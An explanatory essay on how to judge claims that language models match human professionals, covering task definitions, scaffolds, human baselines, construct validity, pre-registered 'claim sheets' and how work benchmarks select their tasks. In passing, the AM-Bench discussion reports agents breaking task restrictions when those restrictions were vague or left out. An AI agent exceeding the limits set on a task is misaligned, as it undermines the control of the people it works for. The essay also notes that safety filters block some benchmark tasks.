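# Judging whether language models do a task as well as humans

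## What it means to say that a model works as well as a human

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer a question or turn a pile of notes into a letter or a summary. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known products built on such models. The companies that sell these products, and many researchers and journalists who follow them, often say that a model now does some piece of professional work as well as a human. This is a *capability claim*, a statement that a given AI system does a given piece of work to a given standard. Whether the claim is true depends, more than most people expect, on what the speaker counts as the work.

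Three results from autumn 2026 look hard to reconcile. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on a set of accounting tasks on which 12 licensed accountants averaged about 37%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects, so its work was at least as good as the professional's on about two in five projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the 41.3% figure from Anthropic's published comparisons. On GDPx, a set of specialist tasks in fields such as chip design and law, the best score in late November was 19.3%, which *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) credits to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

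These results conflict on whether models outclass professionals, lose to them more often than not, or mostly fail. Differences in ability between the three models don't explain the conflict. The oldest of the three got the perfect score, and a single model, Fable 5.2, got 41.3% on the freelance projects and 16.4% on GDPx, although Kan and colleagues point out that safety filters lower its GDPx score by blocking some of the tasks.

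The tests differ in the work they set. In the accounting study, both the people and the model had to find numbers in a company's files, do the sums and fill in a table. A freelance project on the index has to end in finished work that a client would accept, such as an animated advertisement. The makers of GDPx wanted tasks hard enough to leave the best models a lot of room to improve. The percentages also measure different things, since a model can get partial credit for an accounting table but no credit for half an advertisement.

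All three results can be true because each test defines the task differently. A *task definition* specifies what the worker receives, what the worker must deliver, under what conditions, and what counts as done. Changing any of these can change the result for the same model.

### Writing up a meeting

The claim that a model works as well as a human leaves much room for interpretation, even for a routine office task such as writing up a small firm's one-hour project meeting.

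"Writing up a meeting" can mean tasks of very different difficulty. In a test, it might mean turning a clean transcript into half a page listing the decisions. At work, it might mean sitting in the room while five people talk over one another, knowing that "the Leeds thing" is a contract from last year, leaving out the remark about a colleague's health, and getting the notes by five o'clock to a finance director who missed the meeting and will act on them. A model could be excellent at the first task and poor at the second, so two people who disagree about whether AI "can do minutes" may just be thinking of different tasks.

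A language model on its own takes in the meeting transcript and puts out a summary. An *agent* is a model that uses tools to act in steps. In this example, it opens the recording, looks up who attended, drafts the notes, checks a name against last month's minutes and sends the email. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model those tools and feeds the result of each step back to it, so the model can do more than it could alone. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a setup in which the model receives a picture of a computer screen, clicks or types, receives the next picture and repeats the process, with access to more than 30 professional applications.

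Tests nearly always measure a model together with a scaffold. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the details of a scaffold can make a large difference to performance, so a bad score may be due to the scaffold rather than the model.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. A benchmark for summarizing meetings might consist of 200 transcripts and a way of scoring the summaries. The scoring may follow a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as whether the summary records every decision, names a person for each action and contains nothing invented. The scorer may be a person or an *automated judge*, which is an AI model that does the scoring.

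A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Without one, a model's score of 19.3% doesn't show how the model compares with a human specialist, who might have scored 90% or 5%. To get a baseline for the meeting benchmark, the tester would have some people write up the same transcripts and would mark their notes with the same rubric. Many testers skip this, probably because people are slow and expensive. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. The others may be perfectly good for ranking models against one another, but without further evidence they can't show that a model works as well as a human.

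### Four statements that people run together

Much of the confusion about AI and work comes from treating these four statements as if they were one:

- The model passed a test.
- The model does this task as well as these people.
- The model does this kind of work.
- The model can replace the worker.

If a model scores 92% on the meeting benchmark, we know only that it passed a test. The score can also make the model look more capable than it is. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) mention in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark. They add that benchmark makers often intend to compare models with earlier AI systems rather than with people.

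To say that *the model does this task as well as these people*, the tester needs the baseline, measured under the same task definition. The result also depends on who the people are. Six temps who have never met the team will write worse notes than the secretary who has sat in on its meetings for ten years, so a model that ties with the temps does worse than the secretary. Test conditions can also handicap people, as in the study that Barton describes, where the accountants had no colleagues to ask. The comparison therefore supports a *narrow claim* about the tasks and conditions tested, which can still be both true and important.

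*The model does this kind of work* is a *broad claim* because it covers meetings in general, not just the 200 transcripts. It includes board meetings, disciplinary hearings, and site meetings where half the people are on a bad phone line. Adding more transcripts of the same sort would do little to support it. The tester needs a sample that resembles the range of meetings people hold and the conditions they hold them in.

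The claim that a model can replace a worker is about the whole job. The secretary who took the minutes also booked the room, noticed that two people left with different ideas of the deadline, and rang them both. She will have to answer for the minutes if somebody disputes them in three months' time. The claim also covers the cost of the system, the law, and who will now check the notes. Brand and Burnham looked at three benchmarks built from economically valuable tasks and concluded that even very high scores would point to a change in how people do their jobs, with more delegating and checking and less doing, but would not show that AI could do the jobs from end to end. Barton likewise says that the perfect accounting score does not mean that accountants are replaceable.

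An employer can replace a worker with a model that does the job worse, so these statements don't quite form a scale with replacement at the top. If a firm decides that rough minutes for a few pence are good enough, a secretary may lose that part of her job to a model that never matched her. Evidence about whether a model equals a person can therefore mislead about whether it displaces one, and vice versa.

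### Whether the test measures the ability

Judging how well a model does a kind of work from its test score requires assuming that the test measures the ability people say it measures. The degree to which it does is its *construct validity*. The term comes from psychology, where testers have long had to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such things with height. A tape measure can measure height directly, but a tester who wants to measure the ability to write up meetings has to choose something measurable to stand in for it.

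Bean and colleagues break the choice of a stand-in into steps. Researchers start with a phenomenon of interest, choose a task meant to represent it and a metric to score the task, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. In the meeting example, the phenomenon is skill at writing minutes. The task might be to summarise 200 transcripts, the metric might be how many words each summary shares with an expert's, and the claim might be that the model is good at writing minutes.

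Each step can fail without the others. The transcripts might all come from council meetings, where a chair makes everyone speak in turn, so the score would be weak evidence of how well the model summarizes the firm's own noisy meetings. Or the metric might count shared words, so that a summary reading "the team agreed to extend the contract" would score well against a reference reading "the team did not agree to extend the contract", despite getting the one important fact backwards. In both cases, the claim based on the score is wrong even though the score is accurate.

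The most direct way to check whether the meeting benchmark measures note-taking is to see whether its score predicts something people care about, such as how often staff have to correct the model's minutes over the following month. Another is to see which other scores it correlates with. If models that do well on it also do well on other tests of note-taking, and the correlation with trivia quizzes is much weaker, the benchmark is probably measuring something specific to note-taking. If the correlation with trivia is just as strong, it may only be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* makes this argument with two mathematics tests and a geography quiz, using the terms *convergent validity* for agreement among tests of the same ability and *discriminant validity* for the lack of agreement between tests of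 different abilities.

Many benchmark articles don't report checks like these. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, even counting fairly modest evidence such as an argument that the design reflects what users want. The remaining benchmarks could still be sound, but readers have to take that on trust.

Poor validity can lower a score as easily as inflate it. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the same review require answers in a strict format, which can itself cause a model to fail. If a model loses marks for producing minutes in the wrong file type, those lost marks reflect how it handles file types, not how well it writes minutes.

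### Sliding between narrow and broad

In a *motte-and-bailey* shift, someone makes a broad claim ("AI writes minutes as well as people do"), retreats to a narrow one when challenged ("it matched these six temps on these transcripts"), and returns to the broad one once the challenge has passed. Sceptics can make the same move between "AI cannot do this work" and "it failed on these projects", because a failure on particular tasks is as narrow a finding as a success.

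*Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, reported that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks, at a time when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. The figure was right for the agents and freelance projects tested, but the article applied it to remote work as a whole, which includes much more than one collection of freelance projects. The best score on the same index is now 41.3%.

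### Who relies on these claims

An employer who overestimates a model may dismiss a secretary and then, when a client disputes a decision that nobody wrote down properly, discover that keeping those records was also part of her work. Underestimating the model may mean paying for hours of typing that it could have done in a morning. Workers may accept lower pay, or leave a trade that had decades left in it, because a headline made their skill sound worthless. They may also put off learning to use the tools after reading a dismissive headline, and fall behind their colleagues.

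Regulators have to write rules for whole kinds of work, so they need broad claims, but they mostly get narrow ones. If they allow automatic minutes in disciplinary hearings because a model did well on tidy council transcripts, the people misquoted in the minutes suffer for it. The public also loses out if regulators forbid a tool that does the job well. Bean and colleagues say that one consequence of weak benchmarks is policy without a sound basis in evidence.

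Safety evaluators, who test whether a model could be dangerous or speed up AI development, have the most reason to worry about underrating a model. Overrating it wastes effort on precautions and loses them some credibility, but if they underrate it because the scaffold was poor or the tasks tested the wrong things, people will already be using the ability by the time anyone prepares for it. Writing for the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

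## Writing the claim down before testing it

People can reinterpret a claim such as "the model takes minutes as well as an assistant" once they have seen the results. An enthusiast can decide that tidy council transcripts were a fair test, while a sceptic can object that taking real minutes requires knowing about Leeds. Writing the claim down before the test makes this harder. A *claim sheet* is a dated form of about a page with eight fields: the system, the inputs, the deliverable, the working conditions, the human comparison group, the standard of success, the statistic with its threshold, and the population of work that the claim covers.

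The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, advises testers in *Best Practice* (2026) to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) sets out a similar process of deciding what the claim is about, stating it, and then checking whether the evidence supports it.

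### The system, its tools and its budget

The system field records the model's exact version, its scaffold, and the amount of computing it may use. Changing only the scaffold can change the verdict. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 11 of 15 retail customer-service tasks with one scaffold and on 8 of them with another. A shop that required a 60% success rate would have accepted the model only with the first scaffold. But 15 tasks is a very small sample, and chance variation from one trial to the next was nearly as large as the gap.

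Scaffolds can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similar model rankings are across scaffolds, and its scores range from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, with wide margins of error. It recommends testing a model in several scaffolds if the claim is about the model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system if the claim is about a product people will use as is.

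The budget is usually a limit on *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four models three sets of reasoning problems and varied only the maximum length of the output, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The models' rankings changed with the limit on all three sets.

A higher token limit doesn't always help much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on a set of very hard mathematics problems from one million tokens to ten million, and scores rose by about 12 points on average. On a medical benchmark, a far larger increase in the limit added 0.3 points. They also let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right, which added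 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. A client who needs a tax return isn't well served by a dozen versions of which only one is correct, so the sheet should give the number of attempts as well as the number of tokens.

### Inputs, deliverable and conditions

Office tasks often lack information that test tasks tend to include. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks with complete instructions and deleted details, such as which file to use or what makes a customer a "top" customer. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every task in one set of 100 at least once in three tries. With details missing, it solved 47%, rising to 78% when it could question a simulated user. The starting score was perfect because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that the model could do. They also chose half of the altered tasks because every trial run had failed without the missing detail. The size of the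 drop therefore can't be used to estimate the effect in an ordinary office, but it does show that a score can depend heavily on complete instructions.

The conditions should include whether the model can ask questions. On a set of programming tasks in the same study, allowing questions reversed the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat GPT-5.2 by 79% to 69% without questions, but GPT-5.2 rose to 91% when questions were allowed, while Sonnet's score stayed the same. Some tests penalise asking. In *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask for a missing file was recorded as not having finished.

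Time and web access are conditions too. A human assistant with fifteen minutes may lose to a model she would beat with an hour. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that every benchmark declare a policy on web access, since a total ban makes no sense when looking things up is part of the task.

Tax work is a good example of how the deliverable can vary, because several organisations have built tests of it. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, each task is one written question, and only the final written answer counts. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) has a tax edition with 50 assignments, in which agents work from a client's files to produce tax returns, supporting calculations, reviews or advice. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxBench* (2026), which was still under development in July, includes asking the client for missing information. An agent that writes excellent memos but can't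 fill in a form would do well on the Vals test and badly on many of Surge's assignments.

### People, standards and numbers

The sheet has to specify the human group, since a model can match agency temps and still do worse than a secretary who knows the team. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built the *GDPval* tasks, which cover 44 occupations, from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. If a sheet for such tasks listed only "accountants", the group could include first-year trainees.

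Tests and real work most often differ in what counts as success. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, counts a repair as correct if it passes automatic tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human repairs that the projects had in fact adopted. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they could not revise their work after criticism, whereas human programmers usually can. Even so, the models' success rate is about twice as high if the claim is "fixes the fault" as it is if the claim is "writes code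 that the project would accept".

The verdict can likewise depend on whether following the rules counts as part of doing the task. When Huang and colleagues made the restrictions on a task vague or left them out, the agents' completion rate fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that kept to the restrictions fell by 73 points. The second measure is harsh, because it faults agents for breaking some restrictions they were never told about.

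The choice of statistic matters most when a system is unreliable. If an agent has an 80% chance of success at each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The first figure applies if a firm has someone pick the best of three drafts, and the second applies if it sends out the minutes of three meetings unread.

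The threshold then turns the number into a yes or a no. On Surge AI's tax benchmark, an attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria in its rubric, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. If a rubric has 20 equal criteria, an agent can miss one and still pass, but not two. Many of the failed attempts could therefore be nearly finished work, which may be useful or worthless depending on who has to finish it. Evaluators need a separate argument for how large a shortfall against humans they will tolerate, but they have to write that figure down before they see the results.

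The kind of work a test covers limits how far its result generalizes. About 60% of the Vals test concerns federal corporate income tax, and the rest covers other matters a large company's tax department handles. A perfect score would be good news for such a department, but it would be little evidence that the model could handle the tax on a woman's sale of her flat.

### Two sheets for one sentence

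Here is "can summarise meetings as well as an assistant" as a narrow claim and as a broad one, with invented figures.

| Field | Narrow sheet | Broad sheet |
|---|---|---|
| System | One named model version, no tools, one attempt, 20,000 tokens | The same model in the firm's meeting software, with calendar, email and past minutes |
| Inputs | A clean transcript and a list of attendees | The recording, plus anything an assistant could find in the firm's files |
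| Deliverable | Half a page of decisions and actions, with names and dates | Minutes ready to send, in the form that each kind of meeting requires |
| Conditions | No web, no questions; one hour for the assistants | Web access and two questions to the chair, for model and assistants alike; done by five o'clock |
| Human group | Twelve agency assistants new to the team | Assistants with two years or more in the teams they serve |
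| Standard | Every decision correct, nothing invented | The chair would sign without a correction of substance |
| Statistic and threshold | Share of 200 summaries that meet the standard; at most 5 points below the assistants | The same share for each kind of meeting; at most 5 points below in any of them |
| Population | One-hour project meetings with clean transcripts | All the meetings that assistants minute in firms of this sort |

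These findings would count against the narrow claim:

- The assistants do better by more than five points on the 200 transcripts.
- The model had already met the transcripts and their model answers in training.
- The transcripts turn out to come from something other than ordinary project meetings.

Muddled board minutes would not count against the claim, nor would failing to work out what "the Leeds thing" is if the transcript doesn't explain it.

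The broad claim is much easier to damage:

- The model falls more than five points short in any one kind of meeting, even if it does well on average.
- It does well with the temps' knowledge of the team and badly against people who know the team.
- Its minutes are accurate but keep things that should be off the record.
- Mistakes surface months later, when somebody relies on the minutes in a dispute.

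An accurate summary of a meeting can still be unsuitable as formal minutes. Diligent, which sells software to company boards, gives the example of a committee that takes legal advice on an executive's pay. The minutes should record that the committee received advice, discussed the matter and approved or deferred it. A faithful summary might also include the lawyer's reasoning and the directors' first reactions, which the minutes should leave out. MinterEllison's *AICD and Governance Institute*, a law firm's account of guidance from two Australian governance bodies, calls for human judgement to protect the value of board minutes as evidence. Both sources give good reason to test board meetings separately, though neither measures how often models get this wrong.

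### What the client asked and what she needed

The standard is hardest to write when a client's question doesn't match her interests. Surge AI opens its account of the tax benchmark with such a case. Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

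If Anna had lived there throughout, she would have about two years and ten months of residence in the five years before an October 2026 sale, and about two years and seven months in the five years before a January 2027 sale. The agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify, but it left out that each month of delay takes a month of residence out of the five-year period, so she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027. Anthropic's Opus mentioned that deadline in all five of its attempts, and OpenAI's Astra in none of its five.

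One can reasonably argue that Astra did the task. Anna asked about two dates, both at least seven months clear of the deadline, and got a true answer about each. An adviser could add many other warnings, such as one about letting the flat in the meantime or one about an exclusion she had claimed on an earlier home, but a client who gets all of them may miss the one that matters. Taking off points because the agent left out something Anna hadn't asked about also comes close to making it guess the mark scheme. The audit rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counts tests that require something an agent could only guess as a fault in the task, not in the agent.

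But house sales can be delayed, and if a buyer pulled out in January and the next one took until autumn, Anna could owe tax on the whole gain, up to $37,500 at a 15% rate. She couldn't have asked about the deadline because she didn't know it existed, which is partly why people pay advisers. The agent was already using the two-in-five-years rule to answer her, and the deadline follows from that rule by simple subtraction. Under the same audit rubric, the agent is at fault if it fails to use a standard technique that the request reasonably assumes as domain knowledge. Opus's five out of five also shows that an agent could find the deadline without seeing the mark scheme.

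Astra did the task if the claim is about answering tax questions correctly, but not if it is about advising clients, which is the kind of claim Surge AI is testing. One more sentence would have protected Anna from a large and foreseeable loss. Evaluators can settle this beforehand without giving the answer away by adding a criterion to the sheet, such as "advice mentions any deadline within a year of the client's dates that could cost her more than $10,000". Human advisers would have to meet the same criterion. Surge AI's example compares two models, so it doesn't show how many human advisers would have told Anna.

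Surge AI also has a commercial interest. It supplies data to improve models, so a benchmark that the best models fail nine times in ten is good publicity. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Coding Evaluation & Training Data* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta as partners. This interest doesn't undermine the example, because anyone can check the August deadline against a calendar. But Surge AI chose the example, so it may not be typical.

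### Benchmarks that never define what they measure

Many researchers don't define what they measure. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and used keywords, automatic screening and reading to select 445 benchmarks for review. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that specialists widely agree on. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

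These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish on their own websites, which are now the basis for many claims about professional work. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws on the review to call many benchmarks "largely useless", which goes too far. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics. They object to treating it as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

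Their eight recommendations are to define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative tasks, admit the limits of reused data, check whether models have already seen the answers, use statistics, study the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. If there is no agreed definition, they suggest settling what the phenomenon is not, as in "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". This also works for meeting minutes, because people who disagree about what makes good minutes can usually agree that a transcript with the pauses removed doesn't qualify.

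In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models alike. Benchmarks of "reasoning" agreed with benchmarks of "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with one another. The scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as the label did. In one popular test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through prejudice or bad reasoning. Rankings on this test resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests.

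Part of the overlap may come from a general ability that raises a model's score on everything, which Desai and colleagues did not control for. Of the abilities they looked at, only summarising had benchmarks that seemed to measure something distinct.

Readers also can't easily fill in a claim sheet after the results are published. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When several organisations had reported on the same combination, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

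### Work that resists definition

Some people who do the work for a living will object that it can't be defined this way. The secretary finds out what the finance director wants when the first draft comes back heavily corrected. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the same difficulty in programming. Tasks taken from open-source projects grew out of long exchanges between people, so the problem description, the accepted solution and the tests often don't match. A tester who turns such work into a clearly defined task may have removed the part that took skill.

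The objection is right about precision, but testers can still fix a vague standard in advance. "Would you merge this?" is a vague question, but METR decided beforehand who would answer it and what they would know, then measured how inconsistent the answers were. The sheet for the meeting notes can likewise specify that two senior secretaries, who don't know where the notes came from, will decide whether they would send them to the director. It can also include the red ink by allowing both the model and the assistants one round of comments and a second draft. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, even the rubric can change after a first look at the output, as long as the testers record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

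Much professional work is also easier to describe than its practitioners might expect. In *Dolomites*, Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked 266 experts in 25 fields to describe writing tasks from their own jobs on a standard form, with an objective, a procedure, inputs, outputs and notes. They collected 519 tasks, from lesson plans to legal opinions, and other experts judged about 76% of them likely to come up in their field. But the study asked only for text-only tasks that follow a regular pattern, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

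Some meetings change purpose halfway through. For example, people may meet to fix a schedule and end up cancelling the project. The tester can't anticipate that on a form, but can still write down who will judge the minutes and then run the comparison in live meetings, which costs more and yields fewer cases.

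## Choosing the tasks and noticing what is left out

The last field on a claim sheet is the population of work that the claim covers. A tester can't include every meeting that firms hold and has to pick some, and that choice can largely determine the score before any model is run.

Four benchmarks of professional work show how much these choices can differ. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce tests and training material for AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses old freelance jobs collected for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) uses specialist tasks meant to challenge the strongest models.

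| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, about 7 hours each for a person | 480 tasks, about 2 hours each | 240 projects, 29 hours each on average | 206 tasks in 11 fields |
| Origin | Professionals turned their own work into tasks | Professionals wrote them after acting out a project | Freelancers sold work they had already done | Specialist data companies helped to make them |
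| Picked because models fail? | No, apart from a filter against trivial tasks | Writers could try drafts on current models | Not one by one, but content writing was left out as too easy | Yes |
| Usual output | Office documents | A written reply | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Varies by field |
| Top scores | 47.6% (September 2025), 74% (February 2026) | 24% (January 2026), 30% (February 2026), then 75.5% (September 2026) and 82.4% on a revised version | 2.5% (October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026), 41.3% (November 2026) | 12%, then 19.3% (both November 2026) |

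The percentages measure different things. On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, they show how often the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. An APEX-Agents task counts as passed only if the answer meets every criterion on a list.

Brand and Burnham compared three of these benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. In one GDPval task they summarise, the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. It gets the request and a price list, looks up World Health Organization standards on the web, and delivers a spreadsheet.

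In one APEX-Agents task, the model has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under European privacy law. The facts are in a file system that also holds an unrelated client's papers and privacy laws from outside Europe. In one Remote Labor Index project, the job is to turn pictures of a set of earbuds into a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. The freelancer who did it reported spending 60 hours.

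Few people could do all three of these jobs well, and there is no obvious reason a model's score on one should predict its score on another.

### Real jobs and invented ones

Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the freelance hiring website Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way, added a few that they commissioned and others that they found online, and kept 240 of the total.

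Testers who use real freelance jobs, such as animating earbuds, don't have to imagine what clients want, because a client paid for each job. But a collection of old jobs isn't a random sample of freelance work. The freelancers partly chose which jobs to offer, and every project needed a successful human deliverable to compare with the AI's work. That requirement excludes jobs that collapsed because the client kept changing his mind, although dealing with such clients is part of freelancing.

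For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then looked for the occupations where at least 60% of the work is digital and total wages are largest. Experts in each occupation wrote 30 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through an average of five human reviews. GDPval therefore covers a much wider range of work than the other three, but 30 tasks is still a small sample of what an accountant or a nurse manager does in a year.

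Mercor's professionals acted out whole projects in teams for five to ten days, with roles such as partner, analyst and client. In one project, consultants helped a wellness company plan its expansion into new markets. The teams sent emails, did research and made spreadsheets and slides, producing an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote tasks that a model could do using those files. Acting out a project produces some of the clutter of office life without exposing a client's secrets, though Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic the clutter is.

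Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP. They expect most of the revenue from the most capable models to come from a few fields where extra intelligence is worth paying for, so GDPx covers work such as chip design and quantitative trading and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This is a reasonable way to track the strongest models, but it is less useful to an estate agent who wants to know whether a model could write her property listings.

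### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Suppose a model writes acceptable minutes for 800 out of 1,000 meetings. The tester decides that those 800 are too easy and builds a benchmark from the other 200, on which the model scores 0%. A second model that also succeeds at 80% of meetings, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 80% on the same benchmark. It would look far better, even though a firm would have to correct the same number of minutes with either model.

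Real benchmarks rarely select tasks this strictly, but milder selection is common. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could see how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered and adjust the tasks to make them harder. When Vidgen and colleagues later tested eight models, those three scored between 18.3% and 18.4%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the task writers had not used, scored highest, at 24.0% and 23.0%.

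We would expect this pattern if the writers had found weaknesses particular to the three models they used. But there are other explanations, since GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 also scored only 15.2%, even though the writers hadn't used it either.

GDPx openly selects for difficulty. Kan and colleagues write about the expertise needed to make tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time and that are "hard for the right reasons". At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Models already do plenty of useful legal and financial work, so those zeros mainly show that the selection for difficulty worked. Difficult tasks help rank strong models, since a test that every model passes can't tell them apart, but they are much less useful for estimating what share of a lawyer's work a model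 can do.

The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that models do well, but by category. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects, but they didn't remove projects from other categories for being easy. A decision about a single category can change the headline score. If writing had made up a tenth of the index (an invented figure), and a model could do all of it, a score of 15.8% would have become 24.2%.

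Other exclusions probably make the index easier for AI. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't judge immediately in a web browser, such as search-engine marketing and desktop software. Of Upwork's 64 categories, 43 met their criteria and 23 appear in the final set. Brand and Burnham say the index is tilted heavily towards visual work because evaluators had to be able to check the output by looking at it.

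### What the worker is told

Employees often begin a task by working out what it requires. GDPval removes most of that effort by putting the relevant context in the instructions and attached files. To see how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

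The Remote Labor Index also supplies only what each project needs. Brand and Burnham find this less artificial than doing the same for office work, because freelancers often start a project knowing little about the client's business. APEX-Agents instead requires the model to search through irrelevant files, which Brand and Burnham think probably makes its tasks more realistic.

All three benchmarks give the model one set of instructions and grade one set of results. The Remote Labor Index's instructions include "Do not ask any questions." A human freelancer might send the client a rough version of the first earbud animation and ask whether they like it, which could prevent days of work in the wrong direction. The ban handicaps a model that would have asked a good question.

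The ban also removes the need to detect that something is missing. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every brief and asked the freelancers for clarifications or missing materials when necessary, so the model receives a brief that people have already checked and, where necessary, completed. Whether the ban raises or lowers scores overall depends on how well models can tell when to ask, which these benchmarks can't measure.

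The tasks also leave out the business context. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks don't require considering a company's policies or strategy, and that removing private information from the files may make them simpler. The quote for medical equipment, for example, doesn't involve a client who paid late last year and no longer gets a discount from the sales director.

Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though that period were still in the future. A model tested now with web access may be able to look up what happened, which the human expert couldn't do.

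### Time and output

Average times can make tasks sound longer than most of them are. Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval tasks as taking an average of seven hours, but their statistics for the full set give a mean of 8.63 hours and a median of four. One task supposedly took 605 hours. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, so half of them took less than one and a half working days.

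Most of these times are people's own estimates. For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had experts complete 96 tasks that other people had written. The estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours, but the experts took an average of 1.37. The check also revealed minor faults in about a tenth of those tasks. The team corrected them, then looked for similar faults in the remaining tasks.

A short task can be worth more than a long one. Brand and Burnham observe that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, for which clients paid about $600.

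The form of the output also affects the score. In 422 of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks, the model only has to write a reply, which may be a single number such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio. That number can take a lot of work to find, but the model doesn't have to present it to a client. The three leading models scored 4.9 to 7.2 points lower on the tasks where they had to create or edit a file.

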